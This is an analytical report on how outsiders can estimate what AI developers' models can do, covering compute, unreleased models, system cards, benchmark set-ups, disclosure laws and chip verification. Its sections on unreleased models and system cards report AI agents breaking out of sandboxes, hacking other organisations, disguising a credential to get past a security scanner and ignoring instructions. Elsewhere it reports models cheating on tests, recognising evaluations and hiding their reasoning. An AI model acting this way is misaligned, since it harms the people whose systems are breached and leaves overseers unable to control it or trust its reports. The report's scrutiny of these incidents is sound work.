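The lag varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A short lag doesn't prove that the followers could have reached the same level alone. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train on. Developers that learn from a leader's models this way need less compute of their own but depend on the leader having paid for the original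 work.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate it with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. k averaged 0.168 across families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With natural logarithms, the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

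The result is very sensitive to k. The original Llama family alone gives 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of a factor of about 3 per year, from an earlier study by Ho and others. The table gives the figures from Mertens and colleagues as yearly rates, which assumes steady progress between the dates of their data.

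| What is measured | Fall in compute needed per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Methods shared by all developers | About 3.5 times | Mertens and colleagues |
| Methods behind the most capable models | About 6 times | Ho and colleagues |
| The best methods in use at each date | About 9 times | Ho and colleagues |
| Smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest test score | About 6 times | Mertens and colleagues |
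| Smallest model from any developer to reach that score | About 60 times | Mertens and colleagues |

The last row comes from an almost 8,000-fold fall over at most 26 months. It compares record holders at a low level of performance, so using it for the largest models would be a mistake. Small models can also learn from larger ones, whose compute does not appear in the small models' totals.

A smooth yearly rate can also hide big jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over about ten years. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of it came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit grew with the size of the training run, so a developer with little compute would have gained much less.

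These rates can be used to convert a lead in methods into an equivalent lead in compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, being t years ahead has the same benefit as having rᵗ times as much compute. A six-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.7 times (√3) as much compute if r is 3, and about 2.4 times (√6) as much if r is 6. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic could have made up for that with a lead in methods of about four months at the slower rate, or about two and a half months at the faster one.

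### Where compute does track performance

Over a wide enough range of models, compute predicts performance fairly well. Mertens and colleagues compared the training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for release date and developer, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 to about 69 percent correct, or from 80 to about 90.

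The study attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. This estimate comes from splitting up the scores of just two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and uses an implausibly high compute figure for GPT-4.5. With that figure, greater compute accounts for more than the entire 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, it would account for about 2.1 points, which is still most of the improvement. The study reached a similar conclusion when it left out the large proprietary models whose compute figures came from the same outside source.

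Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in performance. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from their compute as models at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times as much. These results are compatible because the models' compute varied enormously, by a factor of more than 1,300 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. When two models differ a thousandfold in compute, the difference usually outweighs differences in method. When they differ by a factor of 1.5, it seldom does. By the study's slope, 1.5 times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 53, while moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of efficiency would raise it to about 78. (Material strength likewise did little to predict the winners in Stephen Biddle's comparison of wars.)

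The study excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because its data do not cover the compute a model uses to produce an answer. It therefore provides little evidence about how well training compute predicts the performance of most leading models since 2025.

Methods and compute are also less separate than this kind of analysis suggests. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to something other than final runs. A developer with more compute can test more ideas at a larger scale, so some of what a regression attributes to a company's methods may come from compute it used earlier.

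### What an analyst can infer from a chip count

A developer's chip fleet sets an upper limit on the training run it can do soon. If OpenAI had used half of its 1.74 million H100e for one 90-day run at 35 percent utilisation, it could have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the estimate for GPT-4.5. The real limit was lower, because the chips were in many places and experiments needed some of them. A larger run would have required taking chips from users, running for longer or getting more out of each chip.

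For DeepSeek the limit was much tighter. SemiAnalysis's early 2025 estimate implies a fleet of about 24,500 H100e. At 35 percent utilisation, those chips would have needed about 17 months to match GPT-4.5's training compute. Yet DeepSeek passed GPT-4.5's ECI score that year with a far smaller training run. The chip count correctly indicated a limit on the size of DeepSeek's training runs, but treating it as a limit on the quality of its models would have been a serious error.

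*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers a better way to use compute as a limit. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimates a score near the top of what developers have achieved after post-training, rather than the average score. An analyst can use this to judge what a developer with good methods might get from its fleet. The estimate needs updating as methods improve.

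A growth rate is often more reliable than the count, because an error of the same proportion every year cancels out. If cooling and other overhead made up the same share of OpenAI's declared gigawatts each year, every yearly estimate would be too high by the same factor, but the growth rate would be right. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the growth in the largest training runs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at about fivefold a year.

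However, fleet growth does not show how fast the training runs behind the best models are growing. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Developers were using their additional chips for experiments and inference, and the models with the most training compute were not always the best.

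Ranking laboratories by their chips is much less reliable. Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but DeepMind's range contains all of OpenAI's. A laboratory with fewer chips may also devote a larger share of them to research. If Anthropic had used 73 percent of its 1.19 million H100e for R&D, about OpenAI's share in 2024, it would have matched the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI was using for R&D at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, but the exact share is unknown.

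Test results, when available, are a better basis than compute for ranking models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a method that summarises 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks as three underlying abilities. These abilities predicted benchmark scores more accurately than compute or the number of parameters did. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the published scores, which can vary with test conditions.

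## Published model lists and system cards and what they omit

Published scores cover only the models that a developer describes or lets outsiders test. A developer's model inventory is the set of models it lists as existing or available, usually on a page of releases or prices. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards, normally published with the model. Neither covers everything the developer has. OpenAI's page of releases for late September to early November 2026 lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not the model that, by the company's account, had just solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

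### Models in use but not on the list

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. On 6 October OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) attributes to the same unnamed model.

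Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published are good evidence that its unreleased model can do research-level mathematics. They are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The ratio of families to problems, 9 percent, is not a success rate, because a family may cover several problems and some results may be unpublished. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

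OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, and acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company withheld the prompts and the compute used on each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results, people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified.

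OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. It reports that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, about two months earlier. Some OpenAI staff were using the model under monitoring when it began to get around restrictions. The company paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited internal use.

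Several other unreleased models became public knowledge only because something went wrong:

- In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. One of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release and had since deactivated, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*.
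- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It named two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and described the third only as an internal model.
- On 20 September an OpenAI research model got past network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports.

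Incidents like these give a skewed sample. They are most likely to involve models given tools and long tasks, and they would not reveal an equally capable model that caused no incident.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withheld it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable at explaining what it had done. Someone relying on the list of released models would have underestimated what OpenAI's models could do.

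Mills (2026) makes the broadest claim, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her about debates inside the companies, and sources said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The mathematics results support this for OpenAI. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But "far more powerful" is imprecise, and strength in mathematics may not extend to every other task.

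A model can also add to a developer's capability without reaching any customer. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents were still working less time than people in June. These figures measure time, so they do not show how much useful research the agents produced.

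### How long models stay internal

Public dates give a rough idea of the delay between a model's internal use and its release. The first clear sign of GPT-6 Astra was a set of ten mathematical results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI attributing them to an internal version of its next major model. The programmer Simon Willison commented on the results on 1 August 2026.

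| OpenAI model | First public sign | Later status | Known interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | No release planned in the following months | Unclear |
| Model behind the Erdős result | May 2026 | Limited internal use on 20 July | About 2 months or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Release began on 3 September | At least 33 days |
| Model behind the 722 manuscripts | 8 September 2026 | Still described as unreleased on 24 November | At least 77 days |
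| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Withheld | No release |

Each interval starts when the public first heard of the model, but OpenAI must have been using it before then. Only GPT-6 Astra has both a start and an end date. Averaging the delays of released models alone would give too short a figure, because it would leave out the models that stay internal longest or are never released.

Release can also be gradual. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced general availability on 9 July after a limited preview, so some customers had the model earlier. The version on sale may also differ from the one that produced the first results. In September OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If so, even a complete list of OpenAI's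 finished models would have been out of date, because it would have left out a model still in training.

Mathematical announcements are a useful sign of coming models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes testing on open research problems as part of development. For *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), the company also ran an internal model on ten research problems. These announcements don't show when a product will follow. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (July 2025) reported that GPT-5 would come out soon but was unrelated to OpenAI's olympiad model.

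### Why names are a poor unit of count

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), they are the same underlying model at the same price. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic mostly limits access to organisations it has verified. The 5.1 versions had the same relationship. TecAdmin lists eight new models from four companies that month, but since Fable and Mythos share one, there are at most seven different underlying models.

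Someone estimating what Anthropic can build should count Fable and Mythos as one model, but someone estimating what an ordinary customer can do with Anthropic's products has to count them separately, because Fable may refuse a request that Mythos would carry out.

OpenAI names each model with a number for its generation and a word for its size and purpose. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026 it released at least seven combinations, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained both models with methods similar to those it used for Astra, so the seven names do not represent seven separate advances. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so an analyst who recorded only "GPT-6.1" would have marked the withheld model as released.

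One name can also refer to different models. OpenAI tested a preview of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI benchmark and later released a final version under the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the final version scored lower. An analyst who applied the preview's score to the final version would have overestimated its capability.

Unnamed models are even harder to count. OpenAI's disclosures from May to September 2026 describe five unreleased models: the Erdős model, the Hugging Face prototype, the mathematics model, GPT-6.1 Astra and the research model from the incident of 20 September. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra was not the September research model. The prototype was not GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was never meant for release, and it was presumably not the September research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it by August.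 The five descriptions therefore cover between three and five different models.

### What a system card covers

System cards are much more detailed than lists of names. The contents pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show that it gives far more space to testing the model than to OpenAI's own use of it. The section on OpenAI's use fits on page 7. Tests of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its users and developer intend, start on page 20. Tests of monitorability, meaning how well people and software can spot misbehaviour in the model's reasoning, run from page 43 to page 70, and the assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

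The card is OpenAI's own declaration, but it includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. These are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own tests because the testers have less interest in a favourable result, although OpenAI still decides which version of the model they can use and for how long.

A card can be correct but incomplete if the tests miss something that appears only in use. OpenAI found this with its long-horizon model. The existing tests had not captured two kinds of behaviour that staff then observed:

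- OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only on an internal messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results to GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the system that was supposed to keep it offline, then submitted its work there. Earlier models had given up.
- When a security scanner blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions, it disguised a login credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a check on individual actions was not enough.

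The first case also left public evidence of an unreleased model's ability. Other participants had seen the method before OpenAI withdrew the submission, and six later record entries cited it. An analyst following the benchmark could have noticed the improvement without knowing which model had produced it.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It gave no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate. One case it classed as low severity was a failed attempt to enter other employees' computing environments, which another reviewer might have considered more serious.

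OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol together. It again has a section on internal deployment, but that section is about those two models. The long-horizon model's failures appeared in a separate article, so an analyst who collected only system cards could have missed them.

### One model with several scores

Most score tables give one number per model, but the number also depends on the test set-up. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9 percent in a set-up using features that OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score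 and does not name the set-up.

OpenAI had already improved the ARC-AGI-3 scores of its older GPT-5.6 with two such settings, as it explained in a separate article. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available in later steps, and the other condensed its record of the task so far. Without such settings, a model may have to rediscover a rule it has already worked out.

Both Astra scores can be correct. The standard set-up is better for comparing developers because it gives every model the same help. The other set-up is closer to what a customer would get by using Astra with OpenAI's features switched on. A ranking that used one company's score from the first set-up and another's from the second would be meaningless.

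The amount of work a developer lets a model do makes a similar difference. OpenAI put the average result among the 722 manuscripts at about three hours of computing by its ChatGPT Pro service, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. For Navier–Stokes, it used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of compute, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. An analyst who ran a low-compute test of a single agent would have learned little about whether the swarm could succeed.

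How evaluators treat cheating can change a score even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated.

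An invented example shows how the figures can vary so widely. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 20, and gets full marks by cheating in the other 40.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon if odds fall quickly | Horizon if odds fall slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 0.67 | 6.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
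| Leave those runs out | 67% | 2 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Count it as success | 80% | 4 | 40 hours | 160 hours |

In the first horizon column, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are then H/t, where H is the horizon and t is the task length, so H is 10 times the odds on ten-hour tasks. In the second column, the odds halve each time the task length quadruples. The odds are then √(H/t), so H is 10 times the square of the odds on ten-hour tasks. Between the top and bottom rows, the success rate doubles, but the horizon becomes 6 times as long in the first column and 36 times as long in the second. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24 times its lowest.

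METR did not regard the June figures as robust. It also considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours can't be taken literally. The lowest figure is the most relevant for a customer who needs the work done honestly. That figure may still understate the model's ability, because the model might have properly solved some of the tasks on which it took a shortcut if the shortcut had not existed.

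### When a test understates or overstates performance in use

A test understates what a system can do when the testers give it less time, fewer tools or poorer instructions than its users will. Safeguards can also lower the score, because a model that refuses hacking tasks will score badly on them whatever it could do with the refusals removed. For this reason, OpenAI reduced the refusals of the models in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A test meant to predict what the public version will do needs the safeguards on, but they should be off if the concern is theft of the model.

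Tests overstate performance in use when their tasks are shorter or clearer than real work, or when the model scores well without doing the task. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so a short test would have overstated how well they followed instructions in long-running use.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in ordinary use, a safety test will overstate its reliability. If it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, the test will understate those skills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these models showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it does not prove that the models changed their behaviour.

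Testers look for such recognition partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If that is right, the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence for those models than for older ones. Testers can instead compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored work inside the company, but outsiders then depend on the company to publish the comparison.

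### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known outside measure of how much AI developers disclose. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first edition in 2023. It scored ten companies on 100 aspects of transparency, including how they built their models, how the models worked and how people used them. The highest scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

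*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers thirteen companies. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average score as 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added questions and companies.

Scores also varied very widely around the average. IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney at 14 each, and reports that neither shared any information about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their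 models. One possible reason is that business customers can demand such information before signing a contract.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true or how capable the models are. Each aspect is worth one point, so a minor disclosure can earn as much as a major one. A company could also score highly by answering thoroughly about the model it sells while keeping a stronger one for internal use.

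Developers withhold models or information for several reasons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI described the olympiad model as a research project. Anthropic limits access to Mythos because it has fewer safeguards against misuse. Companies may also want to protect their methods from competitors. In 2025 OpenAI gave no details of the olympiad model's design or its cost per problem.

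Some employees told Mills that the most advanced models should remain internal, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal would reduce the risk that customers misuse it, but the incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing and training. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If developers kept their best models internal, lists of released models would become a poorer guide to what they can do.

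The companies also have a financial reason to publicise unreleased models selectively. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company can announce its model's successes without mentioning the failures, and outsiders cannot run the model to check. When OpenAI announced the ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted in October. The mathematicians advising OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, and to avoid using them as marketing.

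## Reporting duties and proposals to verify AI declarations

Until recently, AI developers chose what to disclose about their models. The European Union and several American states now require some disclosures, and leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators into their offices. These laws do not require developers to report how many chips they have, and regulators still depend mostly on what developers send them. Researchers have proposed ways to verify declarations about compute, some of them modelled on arms control, but most of the technology is not ready.

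### What the law requires developers to declare

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the EU AI Act's two sets of duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must state how much compute the training took, but the authorities see it only on request.

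Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them for weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which can also classify smaller models as having systemic risk.

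These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In May 2026 it was still relying on developers to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, and developers risk fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

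In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the two laws use the same thresholds. Both cover "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

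Both laws cover models that a developer uses only internally. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York requires similar summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Such a summary may reveal that a powerful internal model exists, but the developer writes it, and it is not an inventory of the developer's models.

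Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits from 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's other requirements as similar to California's. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with its safety obligations, which is different from measuring what its models can do.

| Law | Chips | Training compute | Internal models |
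|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, in documentation that the authorities can request | Disputed while a model is still in testing |
| California SB 53 | No | Only to decide which models the law covers | Yes, through risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only to decide which models the law covers | Yes, through quarterly risk summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently as in California | Apparently as in California | Apparently as in California |

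Compute thresholds can miss capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 is above the American threshold, but the more capable GPT-5 is probably below it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is below even the European one. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but it would not have to publish the American report for a new model with as little training compute as GPT-5. Under these laws, the developer itself makes the first calculation of training compute.

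The penalties also differ in size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $3 million on compute about every 70 minutes. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What regulators have received so far

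In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Mondaq reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) cites Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who explained that developers had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were involved.

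Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that month's incidents before announcing them publicly, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A developer can therefore report every incident it knows of and still give regulators an incomplete list. A developer with better monitoring will also tend to report more incidents than a careless rival.

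Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Some argue that it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this reading to lead to legal disputes. Under this reading, a developer could keep an internal model outside the rules for as long as the model stayed contained.

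On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters adds that AI firms have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

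The state had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. It alleges in its complaint that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which relays this account from another outlet, notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. Both accounts could be true, since a detailed report on one attack gives little information about the other 79 incidents.

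New York has opened a registration portal and created an office to administer the law, but it has yet to receive the first required filings. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the public will also be able to submit suspected incidents, which could help the office find those a developer has missed or left out. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety frameworks.

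### Promises of outside access

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give the results to a board committee. The accord therefore covers unreleased models, but it does not require companies to declare their chips or training compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different checks.

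Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

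Anthropic has since given the broadest access to six researchers from METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their publications, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may disclose that it removed something and say whether it agreed with the removal.

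OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see some unreleased models.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
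- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen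 the arrangements.

These restrictions make more difference to finding out what OpenAI has left out than to checking whether its answer to a particular question is correct. An assessor who can read any message may come across a model nobody mentioned, but one who sees only selected models probably will not. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers of its report should at least be able to learn what it could not check.

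### Proposals for counting the chips

Two research papers set out how governments could verify each other's declarations about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It distinguishes checking that declared uses are what a developer claims (correctness) from checking that there are no undeclared uses (completeness). Checking completeness requires an account of all the chips in known data centres and some assurance that nobody has hidden others.

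*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so a registry could begin at the factory and record each later sale, delivery and move. Comparing makers' shipments with owners' declarations could reveal gaps that the declarations alone could not. For example, if a maker had shipped one million chips and owners had registered 950,000, the owners or the maker would have to explain the other 50,000.

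Chips already in use are harder to register, because a registry has to establish where they are now. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If these were all H100s and could work together at 35 percent utilisation, a training run on them would pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days.

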